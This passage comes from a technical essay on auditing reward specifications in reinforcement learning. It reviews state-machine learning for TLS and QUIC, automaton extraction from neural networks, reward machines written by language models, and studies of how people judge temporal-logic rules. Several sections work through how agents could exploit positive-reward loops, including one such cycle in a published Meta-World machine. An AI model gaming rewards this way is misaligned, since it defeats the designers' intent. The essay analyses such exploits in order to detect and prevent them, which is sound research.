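A program called a test harness turns each abstract message into a real encrypted packet. The harness does not enforce the protocol's rules, so it can send any message at any time.

Because the search in step 3 has to stop at some point, the result is certain to be correct only if the server has at most two more states than the learner found. De Ruiter and Poll note that they would miss a deliberate back door that opens after the same message has arrived 100 times. Learning a server's machine took between six minutes and just over eight hours, and the machines had 6 to 16 states.

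De Ruiter and Poll then inspected the machines by hand. They first looked for extra paths that ended in a successful exchange of data. Next they looked for more states than the protocol needs, unexpected transitions and odd error messages. When something looked wrong, they investigated the cause, sometimes by reading the source code.

They found new security flaws in three of the nine implementations: GnuTLS, OpenSSL and the TLS library that comes with Java. In GnuTLS, one type of message sent during the handshake led into a parallel set of states, because the program had discarded its record of the earlier messages. The Java library had a second path to data exchange that skipped a step needed for encryption. OpenSSL could end up using the same keys in both directions. The developers fixed all three flaws, and de Ruiter and Poll learned machines for later versions too:

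| Implementation | States in flawed version | States in later version |
|---|---|---|
| GnuTLS | 12 | 7 |
| Java library | 9 | 9 |
| OpenSSL | 11 | 10 |

The flaw in the Java library was revealed by an extra path, and would not have been by the number of states, which was nine both before and after the fix.

### Deciding which machine is right

Each implementation produced a different machine, and de Ruiter and Poll concluded that TLS has no single correct one, partly because the specification leaves much of the error handling open. They instead judged the machines by the general principle that a security protocol should have one path to success, or a few if the configuration allows, and that everything else should end in an error. Only one of the nine machines fully met this standard. The principle also rules out some harmless behavior. For example, one implementation tolerated some empty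 messages, but nobody seemed able to exploit this.

Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues worked on the same problem at the same time in *A Messy State of the Union* (2015). According to de Ruiter and Poll, Beurdouche's team built a reference machine by hand and generated tests from it. The team found some of the same flaws.

A later study automated the inspection. Maehren, Erinola and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Internet-Based State Learning of TLS State Machines*, learned machines from live websites with up to 60 types of input. The machines had as many as 39 states, and there were too many of them to read. Their program checks a machine as follows:

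1. It marks every state with no way out as an error state.
2. It follows the machine from the start and marks every transition that the written TLS standards permit. The researchers turned the standards into a list of rules for this step.
3. It reports any other transition that does not lead to an error. Transitions that return to the permitted part are especially suspicious, because they let a connection succeed by a forbidden route.
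4. It reports required messages that the server simply ignores.

The program also tests suspicious sequences on the real server, since the machine is only a hypothesis about it.

Maehren and colleagues obtained 1,304 state machines. Servers for 465 domains ignored messages they should have rejected. Only 33 domains had transitions that left the permitted part of the state machine without an error, and only two had a forbidden route back. After checking the reports by hand, they identified 11 domains where an attacker could tamper with the handshake undetected, and two that leaked information about encrypted data. Most of the deviations did not appear exploitable.

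Comparing implementations with one another avoids the need for a reference machine. In *An Automated Blackbox Noncompliance Checker for QUIC Server Implementations*, Ang, Pope and colleagues (2025) learned 186 machines from 19 implementations of QUIC, a newer internet protocol. They compared the machines in pairs and extracted the shortest sequences on which each pair differed, much like the search in the previous section. They then worked out which implementation was wrong and found 55 faults in total.

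This method fails if every implementation makes the same mistake. One of the QUIC faults occurred in 10 of the 19 implementations, and the comparison presumably exposed it because the others behaved differently.

Ang and colleagues also found a fault in the QUIC specification itself, an ambiguity that left servers open to attack. This is the closest parallel to a faulty reward, because programmers could follow the specification and still produce a vulnerable server.

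Even protocol standards are incomplete. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) notes that the protocols it studies have no complete, authoritative state machine, and that a search for undefined transitions carries over any gaps in the model it starts from. *RFCLLM* (2026) tested how well language models understand protocol documents, which required writing a state machine for each protocol by hand to mark the answers.

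### Neural networks that passed their tests

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates its internal state, a list of numbers, after each one. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) trained such networks to accept or reject sequences, then extracted automata from them.

Weiss and colleagues' learner relies on two kinds of query. The first is whether the network accepts a particular sequence, which the learner answers by running the network. The second is whether a proposed automaton agrees with the network on every sequence, which is probably too hard to determine exactly. Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer by comparing the proposed automaton with a second, cruder one, which they build by grouping similar internal states of the network, starting with a single group.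 When the two automata classify a sequence differently, running the network on it shows which is wrong. If the proposed automaton is wrong, the sequence is a counterexample for the learner. If the cruder one is wrong, the method splits a group and compares the automata again.

Every counterexample is therefore a real input on which the automaton and the network differ. Real inputs also support every state in the final automaton, so no state can result from having too little logged data, as the spurious states described earlier did.

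One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training and 2,000 test examples correctly. But the extraction method found in 1.6 seconds that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no counterexample in 400 seconds.

The learned automaton was of little use here. Just before the search ran out of time, it had 134 states and its accuracy on the training examples was close to chance. Three of the seven counterexamples the search produced did expose the fault, because in each the network had accepted something that was not an email address. In the other four, the network was right and the automaton was wrong. Weiss and colleagues could tell these cases apart because they had written the rule for a valid address themselves.

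Another network was trained to accept sequences in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, with letters scattered among them. It also scored 100 percent on its training and test examples. After 9.5 seconds, the learner proposed the seven-state automaton that the researchers had intended. An auditor who stopped there would have approved the network. After another 85 seconds, the search found that the network accepted "aca11", which contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5. By the end of the 400-second limit, the automaton had grown to 118 states.

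A reward machine that matches the designer's intention may likewise be an early guess by the learner, so the auditor also needs to know how thoroughly the learner searched for counterexamples.

The method works best on networks without faults. It extracted the correct automaton for each of seven small benchmark languages in under two seconds. When a network had failed to learn its language, the automaton usually became very large and the search timed out, so the automata were hardest to read for the networks with the most faults.

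This is less of a problem for rewards that people write as code. For example, a reward for the coffee task that leaves out the plants has a smaller automaton than one that includes them. A reward computed by a neural network could be more like the email classifier, with many small exceptions that no compact automaton can express.

Later work extends this extraction to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) criticises a method that trains a recurrent network to imitate the transformer and then extracts an automaton from the recurrent network. The automaton then describes the recurrent network, which may differ from the transformer. For the same reason, an auditor of a reward should query the reward itself, not an agent's estimate of it.

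### Querying a reward

The auditors in these studies could try any sequence, which is often also possible for a reward in a simulator. *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2020) describes an algorithm that steers the agent towards the sequences the learner needs to infer the reward. The algorithm was more efficient than the comparison methods in the paper's case studies.

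The coffee robot shows that such queries can require few steps. Its four events can form 4⁴ = 256 sequences of length four. If the robot needs about 10 steps to bring about each event, trying every sequence takes at most 10,240 steps, far fewer than the agents of Xu and colleagues needed for training. The auditor would see the repeated bonus in sequences that begin with coffee, tip, coffee and the missing penalty in those that begin with coffee, plant, office. A query learner would need fewer sequences, because it tries only those that help it define states and transitions.

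Queries also make the learner try the plant event in every state it knows, so a missing plant arrow cannot be due only to the robot never having touched a plant.

Rewards are harder to query than TLS servers in some respects. A test harness can send a server messages in any order, but a robot has to move through its environment. In the grid where every route to the office passes the coffee machine, no query can show what happens when the robot arrives without coffee. An auditor who can call the reward code directly avoids this limit, but may then spend time on sequences that never occur. With a physical robot, the auditor would also have to damage real plants to find out whether the reward penalises doing so.

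Learning also becomes much less reliable when the auditor does not control the system. Maehren and colleagues started with 7,337 domains. Learning finished for only 22 percent of the 5,851 that supported TLS on the usual port. Slow or inconsistent replies were a major obstacle, because the learning algorithm relies on the same sequence of messages always getting the same reply.

When a server contradicted an earlier reply, their program repeated the sequence seven times and kept the most common answer. This is sensible when network delays cause the contradiction, but it could hide a fault in a reward. For example, the bug from the cookie section gives a reward of 1 for 10 percent of pickups and 0 for the rest. If those pickups are random, the chance that at least four of seven repeats show the reward of 1 is about 0.3 percent. The program would almost always record 0, and the learned machine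 would not show the bug. An auditor of a reward should therefore keep the contradictory replies.

A learner that tests only a few events beyond the known states would also miss a fault with a rare trigger, such as a large bonus in the reward code for the hundredth pickup in an episode. De Ruiter and Poll would have missed the back door for the same reason.

### What takes the place of a written standard

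The larger difficulty is deciding whether the reward is wrong once the machine has been learned. A TLS server can be checked against written standards, and Weiss and colleagues had an exact rule for each network. In reinforcement learning, the reward is itself the specification that the agent is supposed to follow. Checking it therefore requires validation, which means asking whether a specification matches what people want. A designer who had an exact rule for the coffee task could have used that rule as the reward.

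Designers may still be able to check a reward against existing rules, such as traffic law for a driving reward or the building's safety rules for an office robot's reward. These rules cover only some of what the designer wants, but someone else wrote them, so they may include things the designer forgot.

General principles can also help, as they did with TLS. The cycle test relies on the principle that an agent should not earn more reward by repeating part of a task than by finishing it.

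The principle that de Ruiter and Poll used needs more adjustment for reward machines. In a security protocol, anything that is not explicitly allowed should end in an error. In most reward machines, however, an irrelevant event leaves the state unchanged, so a program that treated every such event as a fault would report faults constantly.

A list of ignored events could still be useful. In the automaton for the coffee task, reaching the office, treading on a plant and tipping the cup have no effect before the robot has coffee. Once it has coffee, returning to the coffee machine and treading on a plant have no effect. A designer could read these five entries in a minute. For larger automata, the program could report only the events that have no effect in any state. In the coffee task, that list would contain only plants, and nobody would have to think of plants during the audit to find them.

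Ang and colleagues simplified their machines in two ways that would remove this evidence from a reward machine. They deleted every transition that returns to the same state, which in one case removed up to 90 percent of the transitions, and they ignored the outputs when comparing machines. These steps made the QUIC machines easier to analyse, but in a reward machine the first would delete the harmless-looking plant transitions and the second would leave the rewards out of the comparison.

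Comparing several versions could work for rewards if different people wrote them for the same task. If one designer penalised trampled plants and another forgot to, the comparison would show the difference, and they could discuss which reward was right. It would probably also show many differences in bonus size, just as the TLS machines differed in their error messages.

Such a comparison works only if the designers make different mistakes. QUIC had 19 implementations from separate teams, but most tasks have one reward. The experiment by Booth and colleagues suggests that designers may share mistakes, since most participants chose rewards by ranking situations. Two people who work that way could write rewards with the same loop, and comparing them would not reveal it.

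## People correcting reward machines written by language models

Comparing versions of a reward requires a second version, which a language model can now write from a description of the task. Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) produced reward machines this way in *ARM-FM*, and people corrected some of them before the final training runs. The language model writes these machines from text, without fitting them to a reward signal, so they cannot copy a faulty reward. They are useful here as evidence about human review, because they are small enough to read and the paper lists what people changed.

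### How ARM-FM writes a machine

One model, the generator, receives a description of the task and an image of the environment. It writes the reward machine's states, transitions and rewards, along with the Python functions that detect each event and a short instruction for each state, such as "pick up a blue key". A second model, the critic, comments on the draft, and the generator revises it over several rounds. A person can replace the critic in any round. The generator then receives all earlier drafts and comments, followed by the person's remark.

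During training, the agent receives the machine's rewards in addition to the environment's own reward, which in these tasks the agent gets only when it succeeds. It also receives the instruction for the machine's current state.

The critic for the event code uses a checklist that requires a function of the same name for every event in the machine and forbids unused functions and comments. These rules mostly check the code against the machine and cannot establish that the machine specifies the right task. The published code also breaks the rules, at least if the same checklist applied to every task. In the KeyCorridor task, no arrow uses the function for reaching the goal. In the UnlockToUnlock task, the function for entering the goal room only tests whether the agent is in the five leftmost columns, under a comment that begins "Example check".

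### What people changed

Creus Castanyer and colleagues report how people were involved in seven groups of tasks. People intervened in three of the groups. In the other four, nobody changed a reward machine, although for the simplest of these a person confirmed that the machine was correct after three rounds.

In UnlockPickup, the agent has to fetch a key and unlock a door. The draft reward machine had an arrow for picking up the key but none for dropping it, so an agent that dropped the key would have kept receiving the instruction for an agent that still had it. A reader who knows that the agent can drop things can find this fault without watching the agent, by asking what could undo each state.

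The language models did not consistently include an arrow for a dropped key. The machine for KeyCorridor lacks one, even though a person reviewed it, while the machine for BlockedUnlockPickup, a similar task, has one that no person asked for.

Adding the arrow also created a risk that the agent would collect the reward for the key repeatedly. In the draft, the agent could earn this reward only once, because no arrow led back to the state without the key. The new arrow completes a loop, like the coffee robot's tipping loop, that would have earned the agent 0.1 per pickup. The revised machine offsets this gain by also deducting 0.1 when the agent loses the key.

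In KeyCorridor, the agent searches several rooms for a key and then unlocks a door. A person told the generator to add intermediate rewards and suggested crossing doors or entering new rooms as signs of progress. A diagram shows how many rewards there are, but whether there are too few depends on how easily the agent finds its way by trial and error. The reviewer probably knew this from training runs or similar games. Sparseness also doesn't make a reward misspecified, since a machine that rewards only success may describe the task perfectly.

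The correction made the machine a less accurate model of the task. The only transition out of the corrected machine's start state requires the agent to stand in the purple doorway without the key. An agent that got the key first would receive no reward from the machine for opening the right door.

In Meta-World, a simulated robot arm moves objects to a given place. Under the original reward values, the robot grasped the object but left it where it was. A person rescaled some of the rewards without changing the reward machine's events.

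With the published values, a robot that approaches the object, grasps it and stops receives a reward of 0.60 from the machine, and one that finishes the task receives 2.90. Creus Castanyer and colleagues describe the original problem as a local minimum, which suggests that finishing also earned more reward under the old values but the robot had settled on grasping before discovering this. Somebody probably saw the problem in the robot's behaviour, because it depends on how much harder carrying is than grasping, which a diagram could not have shown.

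None of these corrections added a prohibition or removed a reward that an agent could collect repeatedly. The list also omits how many people reviewed the machines, how long they took, and whether they found the dropped-key fault by reading the machine or after a failed training run.

### When intermediate rewards are safe

Creus Castanyer and colleagues state a proposition about when the machine's extra rewards do no harm. It has two conditions:

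- No cycle in the machine has a positive total reward.
- The reward for finishing is greater than the total reward of any run that does not finish.

They claim that if both hold, a policy that is optimal for the machine's rewards is also optimal for the original task, but they only sketch a proof. In their main example, the agent gets a reward of 0.1 when it picks up the key and -0.1 when it loses the key, for a total of zero.

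The total is zero only without discounting. The experiments used a discount factor of 0.99. If the agent drops the key 10 steps after picking it up, the lap is worth

0.1 − 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.0096.

So the cycle has a small positive value that an undiscounted check misses. If the agent also takes 10 steps to pick the key up again, repeating the cycle forever is worth 0.1 / (1 + 0.99¹⁰), or about 0.053. A goal reward of 1 is worth more than that even when it is 293 steps away.

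The leftover value gives the agent no reason to keep dropping the key. Once the agent has the key, another lap loses 0.1 at the start and regains it only later, for a net loss of about 0.0096. Holding the key for ever is worth 0.1, almost twice as much as repeating the cycle endlessly.

Discounting could still matter in a task that requires the agent to put the key down before it finishes. By delaying a penalty of 0.1 by one step, the agent gains 0.001, but by delaying a goal reward of 1, it loses 0.01. The agent would gain by stalling only if the penalty were larger than the goal reward.

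Creus Castanyer and colleagues call the key's rewards "potential-based", but this is only approximately right because the rewards leave out the discount factor. *RM-VLM*, which also uses a language model to write reward machines, uses the exact form. For the key, that form would give the same numbers as the repaired pickup bonus in the coffee example.

The proposition has a larger gap, which appears even in machines without cycles. Suppose an agent can reach the goal in 10 steps, or in 20 steps by way of a landmark halfway along the longer route. The machine gives a reward of 0.25 at the landmark and 1 at the goal. It has no cycles, and the reward at the goal is larger than all earlier rewards combined, so both conditions hold. In the original task, the short route is worth 0.904 and the long one 0.818. With the machine's rewards, the long route is worth 1.044, so the best policy is to take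 it. The agent still reaches the goal, but in twice as many steps. Potential-based rewards with a potential of 0 at the goal would avoid this, because their discounted total from the start to the goal is the same on both routes.

### A loop that the reviewers missed

According to Creus Castanyer and colleagues, all the machines in their experiments satisfy the condition on cycles. The paper prints six machines, so we can check both conditions by addition:

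| Task | Did a person correct it? | Highest cycle total | Rewards before finishing | Reward for finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | no | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | no | −0.1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| UnlockToUnlock | apparently | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 or 1 |
| KeyCorridor | yes | no cycle | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| Craftium | no | no cycle | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Meta-World | yes | +0.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

The word "apparently" is there because the paper's description of the corrected UnlockPickup machine matches the machine it prints under UnlockToUnlock. The fourth column counts each reward once.

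The Meta-World machine has a cycle that earns the robot a net reward of 0.20 each time. The robot gets 0.20 for coming near the object and 0.40 for grasping it. Letting go gives a reward of -0.40 but returns the machine to the start state, so the robot can get the 0.20 for being near the object again, probably without moving.

Suppose the robot comes near the object at step 0, grasps it at step 2, lets go at step 4 and counts as near it again at step 5. With a discount factor of 0.99, repeating this loop forever is worth about 4.24. Finishing the task earns at most 2.90 from the reward machine, even without discounting, plus whatever reward the environment gives for success. If every part of the loop takes twice as long, repeating it is worth about 2.25, and finishing could be the better choice.

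If the paper prints the machine it used, that machine, with five states and nine rewards, contains an exploitable loop. A person had adjusted those rewards, and the paper says that no such loop exists. The paper doesn't give the old values, so the adjustment itself may have created the loop. A simple repair would be to set a penalty of 0.60 for letting go, or to redirect that arrow to the state for being near the object. The cycle test would have detected the loop.

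No agent is known to have used the positive cycle, and in most of the Meta-World tasks, agents trained with the machine succeeded more often than agents trained with only the environment's reward. This is a single case, and nobody set it up to test reviewers. Still, expert readers missed the cycle even though the diagram was small and a stated rule prohibited positive cycles.

Several machines fail the second condition if we count only the machine's rewards, though this matters less. In KeyCorridor and Craftium, the rewards come one after another and cannot repeat, so an agent that has collected the early ones still gains by finishing.

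The UnlockToUnlock machine has a more doubtful ending. It gives a reward of 0.3 for entering the goal room and 1 for picking up a ball, and either event leads to the final state. If the ball is in the goal room, an agent will normally enter first, receive 0.3 and never get the 1 from the machine. A reader can see this in the diagram, but only by considering where the ball is.

The printed Craftium machine, for a Minecraft-like game in which the agent collects wood, stone, iron and finally a diamond, also contains an error. It attaches all four rewards to the arrow for wood, so taken literally it would give no reward for the other three materials. The agents did learn the whole sequence, so the training code probably handled the rewards correctly, and the table above assumes that each reward belongs to its own material.

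### A thousand machines judged by another model

For the remaining group of tasks, Creus Castanyer and colleagues took 1,000 tasks from XLand-MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with varying rules. In one task, the agent has to put a blue pyramid next to a purple square, which produces a red circle, and then take the circle to a green goal. Several openly available language models wrote a reward machine, event code and instructions for each task. Another language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, judged whether the results were correct, and people did not intervene in any of the tasks.

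Larger models wrote correct reward machines and code much more reliably than smaller ones. Qwen3-32B was among the best, and Mistral-Small was better at writing valid machines than correct event code. These results are based on a judge model's ratings, and the judge is from the same family as one of the best generators, so the two may miss the same mistakes. Training adds little evidence, because the experiment on learning many tasks at once used only ten tasks.

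The example task also includes a yellow circle that can make the task impossible. A carefully written machine might have a rejecting state for this, but a judge that only checks whether the machine describes the route to the goal could approve a machine without one. Since XLand-MiniGrid defines its goals and rules in a formal language, a program could instead simulate event sequences under those rules and check whether the machine accepts exactly the successful ones.

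*RM-VLM* reports a stricter check. Experts wrote reference machines for 12 tasks, and the language model wrote ten machines for each task. Of these 120 machines, 114 gave the same results as the reference on every trace. The other six were malformed, which a program can detect. When the model also received the experts' list of events, all 120 machines matched.

These results concern the translation of commands into reward machines. One command tells the agent to collect three balls in order "but never pick up a box", so the prohibition was already in the text. If the person giving the command had forgotten to mention the boxes, an expert working from it would presumably have left them out too, and the expert's machine would still have matched the language model's.

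### When the text and the reward disagree

A reward machine written from text is more useful for auditing when a program compares it with the rewards an agent receives. Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues (2024) combine such a machine with this comparison in LARL-RM, an algorithm they present in *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to speed up training, and they report that LARL-RM reached the best policy about 30 percent sooner in two driving examples.

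The algorithm prompts GPT-3.5-Turbo to act as an expert on American traffic rules and explain how to carry out the task. Further prompts turn the answer into an automaton that accepts or rejects sequences of events. The learner then looks for the smallest reward machine that reproduces the stored traces and gives positive rewards only for sequences the automaton accepts.

In the driving examples, the car may turn right only if the light is green and there are no cars or pedestrians in the way. The reward in the paper enforces all of this. Suppose instead that the designer forgot the pedestrians, but the automaton includes them. LARL-RM would then proceed as follows:

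1. The car turns while a pedestrian is crossing and receives a reward of 1. The current machine predicted 0, so the algorithm stores the trace as a counterexample.
2. The algorithm finds that the automaton rejects a sequence that earned a positive reward.
3. If its budget of queries allows, it adds the sequence to the prompt and asks the language model for a new automaton.
4. It learns a new reward machine that reproduces the trace, and ignores any automaton that still contradicts it.

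In effect, the algorithm prompts the language model for traffic rules that allow the car to turn in front of a pedestrian. When the budget runs out, it continues with the rewards alone. Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues prove that, with long enough episodes, the learned machine almost surely ends up equivalent to the actual reward, however bad the language model's answers are. The algorithm therefore resolves every conflict between the language model and the reward in favor of the reward, without warning anyone about the conflict.

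This is reasonable under their assumption that the reward is correct and the language model may be wrong. In their second example, the reward depended only on reaching the destination, but one automaton also required the car to pass through a particular intersection. The automaton was wrong, and a warning to the designer would have been a false alarm.

With very little extra code, the check in step 2 could still alert a designer. Before changing the prompt, the program could save the sequence, the reward and the automaton that rejected the sequence. The designer would then decide whether the language model, the reward or a detector was at fault, which should take a few seconds in the pedestrian example.

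In the coffee task, an automaton that accepts only deliveries without trampled plants would conflict with the reward on the sequence coffee, plant, office, which would expose the missing penalty. It would also conflict with the reward on the first coffee pickup, because the designer deliberately gave a bonus of 0.1 there. The designer should dismiss only that one sequence, not every reward for coffee, or the program would also stop reporting the sequence coffee, tip, coffee.

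The check can catch a reward given for a sequence the automaton rejects, but it misses rewards that are too low for accepted sequences and positive rewards of the wrong size. It also catches a violation only after the agent commits it, unless someone tests the automaton's rejected sequences directly on the reward code.

Until a conflict occurs, the automaton can make the learned machine misleading. If no trace contains a turn in front of a pedestrian, the learner still cannot give such a turn a positive reward, because the automaton rejects it. The machine then contains a prohibition that might not be in the reward, as with the sink in the coffee example. An auditor should therefore also learn a machine from the traces alone and compare the two.

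Because the automaton comes from a language model and not from the designer, it can contain a rule that the designer forgot. In the published example, the prompt was only about how to turn right at an intersection, but the model's answer included checking for traffic and pedestrians. If the prompt uses a fixed list of events, the rule about pedestrians can enter the automaton only if pedestrians are on that list. Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues also describe a way of prompting that doesn't need a list in advance.

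Each revision makes the automaton less independent of the reward, because the language model is changing the automaton to match it. Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues also tested a version that never revises the automaton. That version sometimes learned more slowly when the automaton was wrong, which is a good reason to prefer revisions when the goal is training. For an audit, the first automaton is the one to keep, because the model wrote it before seeing any rewards.

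## How well people judge formal specifications

Most of the checks described so far end with a person deciding whether a machine, or a short trace from it, matches what the designer wanted. Abate and colleagues assume people can do this, and the list of corrections to ARM-FM's machines includes only the faults someone found. To measure how often people miss faults, researchers need specifications with known correct answers.

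The best evidence of this kind comes from temporal logic, a family of languages for stating what must happen over time. Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Signal temporal logic (STL) also handles measurements and time limits. An STL rule could require the coffee robot to stay more than one cell away from every plant from step 0 to step 30, and to be at the office at least once in that period.

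### Approving the rules of a game

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, had 62 adults judge rules like these for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team has to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red agents, which never move. Each question gave a map and a set of rules for blue's movements, and participants chose one of three answers:

- The rules are valid, because every plan that obeys them wins.
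- The rules are invalid, because no plan can obey them.
- The rules are invalid, because a plan can obey them and still lose.

The last group includes, for example, rules that require blue to reach the flag by step 20 and be home at step 30 but do not mention a red agent standing on the way. These rules permit both a winning plan and a losing one. This is the closest match in the experiment to a missing constraint.

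Most participants were volunteers from the general public, but the researchers also recruited from research groups in formal methods, a branch of computer science concerned with mathematical specifications and proofs. After a tutorial and practice questions, each person answered 30 questions drawn at random from 60. The rules appeared as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees.

On average, participants answered 45 percent of the questions correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would have given 33 percent. Always answering "valid" would have given about 50 percent, because half of the 60 sets of rules were valid.

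Participants gave significantly more right answers than wrong ones on valid rules, with an effect size (the difference divided by the standard deviation) of 0.82, but more wrong answers than right ones on rules that allowed a loss, with an effect size of −1.12. By convention, an effect size above 0.8 in either direction is large. Siu and colleagues describe this as an affirmation bias, a tendency to approve rules whether or not they are valid. They suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

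Neither the format nor the complexity of the rules significantly affected accuracy. Participants preferred the English text but were not significantly more accurate with it, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the whole problem. The rules were fairly short, with 17 to 49 symbols, so we can infer little from the experiment about much longer ones.

Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to score slightly higher (rank correlation 0.28). The 13 who were familiar with formal methods were very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. With only 13 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but it gives no reason to treat an expert's confidence as a sign that a specification is correct.

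### Claims of readability without readers

Siu and colleagues also checked how other researchers supported the claim that people can easily interpret temporal logic. They searched the Web of Science database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that combined temporal logic with terms such as "interpretable" or "explainable". Of the 38 results, 25 made a relevant claim. Three of these cited social science research in support, but none built that research into its method, and none tested whether anyone other than its authors could interpret the specifications.

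The claims may still be true, but when such a paper calls something "interpretable", a reader can't assume that an experiment showed it. The same is true of the papers on learning reward machines discussed above, most of which did not run tests with human readers.

Siu and colleagues summarise earlier studies of how people read Z, a specification language. Vinter and colleagues found that computer scientists trained in Z often applied their habits from everyday language, especially when a specification referred to real things. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer found that students in a class on specification interpreted symbols correctly 89 percent of the time but incomplete operations only 63 percent.

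### Making people produce examples

In *STL*, a follow-up with the same short title, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested a common teaching method. They expected people to judge rules better if they first had to work out what the rules allow. The 55 participants played a similar game, in which a blue agent has to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player. Each participant judged ten sets of rules as valid or invalid.

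The researchers compared three groups. The control group only answered "valid" or "invalid". The other two groups had to draw paths for the agent before each answer. To answer "valid", a participant had to draw three paths on which the agent obeyed the rules and won. To answer "invalid", they needed only one path on which the agent obeyed the rules and lost. In one of these two groups, a program checked each path and rejected any that broke the rules.

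| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No paths required | 62% ± 13 | 20 min |
| Paths without feedback | 66% ± 16 | 36 min |
| Paths with feedback | 67% ± 16 | 40 min |

All three groups did better than chance (50 percent), and overall accuracy was 65 ± 15 percent. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, although drawing paths roughly doubled the time participants spent.

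The groups were too small to rule out a useful gain. After exclusions, the feedback group had 15 people and the control group had 13. Based on the spreads in the table, a 95 percent confidence interval for the benefit of paths with feedback runs from about −6 to +16 percentage points. Hurley and colleagues also note that they tested a single session, whereas many of the studies that found strong effects of this teaching method lasted a semester or longer.

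Part of the difficulty was that, without feedback, 34 percent of the paths participants drew broke the rules they were supposed to obey, so many participants were reasoning from false examples. Correct examples could also mislead people. When the rules were invalid, participants who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed the rules. Finding three winning paths shows that someone understood the rules well enough to follow them, but not that every path wins.

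A designer who tests the faulty coffee reward this way could easily produce three deliveries that all earn the full reward and don't involve a plant.

One participant used a better strategy, imagining a robot that was trying to get tagged and checking whether the rules would stop it. The equivalent for a reward machine would be to imagine a robot that tries to earn the full reward while doing as much damage as possible. A reader who sees "plant" on the list of events would then quickly think of the path coffee, plant, office. Nobody has tested whether people can learn this habit.

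### Why 45 and 65 percent are not comparable

The higher score in 2024 does not show that people had become better at the task or that the new game was easier, because the two experiments were scored differently. In 2023, a participant who correctly rejected a set of rules but chose the wrong reason got no credit, and chance was 33 percent. The 2024 experiment did not ask for a reason, and chance was 50 percent.

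The figures still aren't comparable if we adjust for this by assuming that people either know the answer or guess evenly among the options. Under that assumption, participants knew the answer to about 18 percent of the questions in 2023 and 30 percent in 2024, but the 2023 participants leaned towards approval instead of guessing evenly.

The 2024 rules were also longer, with 43 to 97 symbols. Hurley and colleagues excluded eight participants who had given up, for instance by spending less than a minute per question in the control group. Including them would probably have lowered the average.

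If every participant in 2024 had a 65 percent chance of answering each question correctly, scores over ten questions would still have a standard deviation of about 15 points, which is what Hurley and colleagues observed. Their data therefore give little evidence that some people were better at the task than others. In 2023, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 9 points over 30 questions, but the observed figure was 20. Some of the 2023 participants were clearly better than others, so a team that wanted reliable reviewers could try to select them with a test, though ten questions would probably be too few.

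In the 2024 study, whether a set of rules was valid had no significant effect on how accurately people judged it, so the bias towards approval did not clearly recur. The procedure may have offset the bias, because two of the groups had to draw three paths to approve a set of rules but only one to reject it.

### A rule that allows more than its author meant

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) found that people can also misread individual operators in LTL. They collected common mistakes from 90 students and then tested 57 students in a later class, 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. Some questions required translating a formula into English, and others the reverse.

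| Group | Errors, formula to English | Errors, English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, aloud | 24% | 47% |

Reading was easier than writing for every group. This slightly favours learned machines, because a reviewer only has to read them, while someone has to write the independent rules and hand-written machines that earlier sections recommended for comparison. But the reviewer also has to decide whether a machine permits anything bad, which is harder than translating a formula.

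One question asked for a formula meaning that a red light is on in exactly one state, which need not be the first. A researcher answered:

eventually (Red and after (always (not Red)))

Here "after" means "in the next state". The formula appears to describe a light that comes on once and then stays off. Consider, however, a light that is on, off, on, and then off forever. At the third state the light is on, and from the fourth state it is never on again, so the formula is true even though the light came on twice. The mistake is to read "eventually" as "the first time". A correct version says that the light is off until a state in which it is on and after which it stays off:

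(not Red) until (Red and after (always (not Red)))

Students made the same mistake, and Greenman and colleagues had also seen it in a robotics paper and in talks.

The mistake would matter for the coffee robot. Suppose the designer wants a rule against the tipping loop and writes the first formula with "coffee" in place of "Red", intending it to mean that the robot picks up coffee exactly once. In the 1,000-step episode calculated earlier, the robot makes 99 pickups and one delivery. No pickup follows the 99th, so the episode satisfies the rule. Every finished episode with a delivery has a last pickup, so the rule requires only at least one pickup, and a program that checked every episode against it would not detect the loop.

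The automaton for the mistaken rule for finished episodes needs two states, and a second pickup leaves its state unchanged. The intended rule needs a third state to reject episodes with a second pickup. A diagram might make the mistake easier to notice than the formula does, but the reader would still have to notice that a state is missing.

The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out an "always". In LTL, the formula "not plant" applies only to the first state, so a robot could obey it by waiting one step before stepping on a plant. A similar mistake in a reward machine would be to draw the plant arrow from Carrying coffee but forget the one from No coffee. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to sequences that end, as a robot's episodes do.

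In the original study, participants also judged whether given traces satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed those answers and found signs of the same bias. In one of the three rounds, correct answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones for traces that satisfied the formula, but not for traces that violated it.

### Do these results apply to state diagrams?

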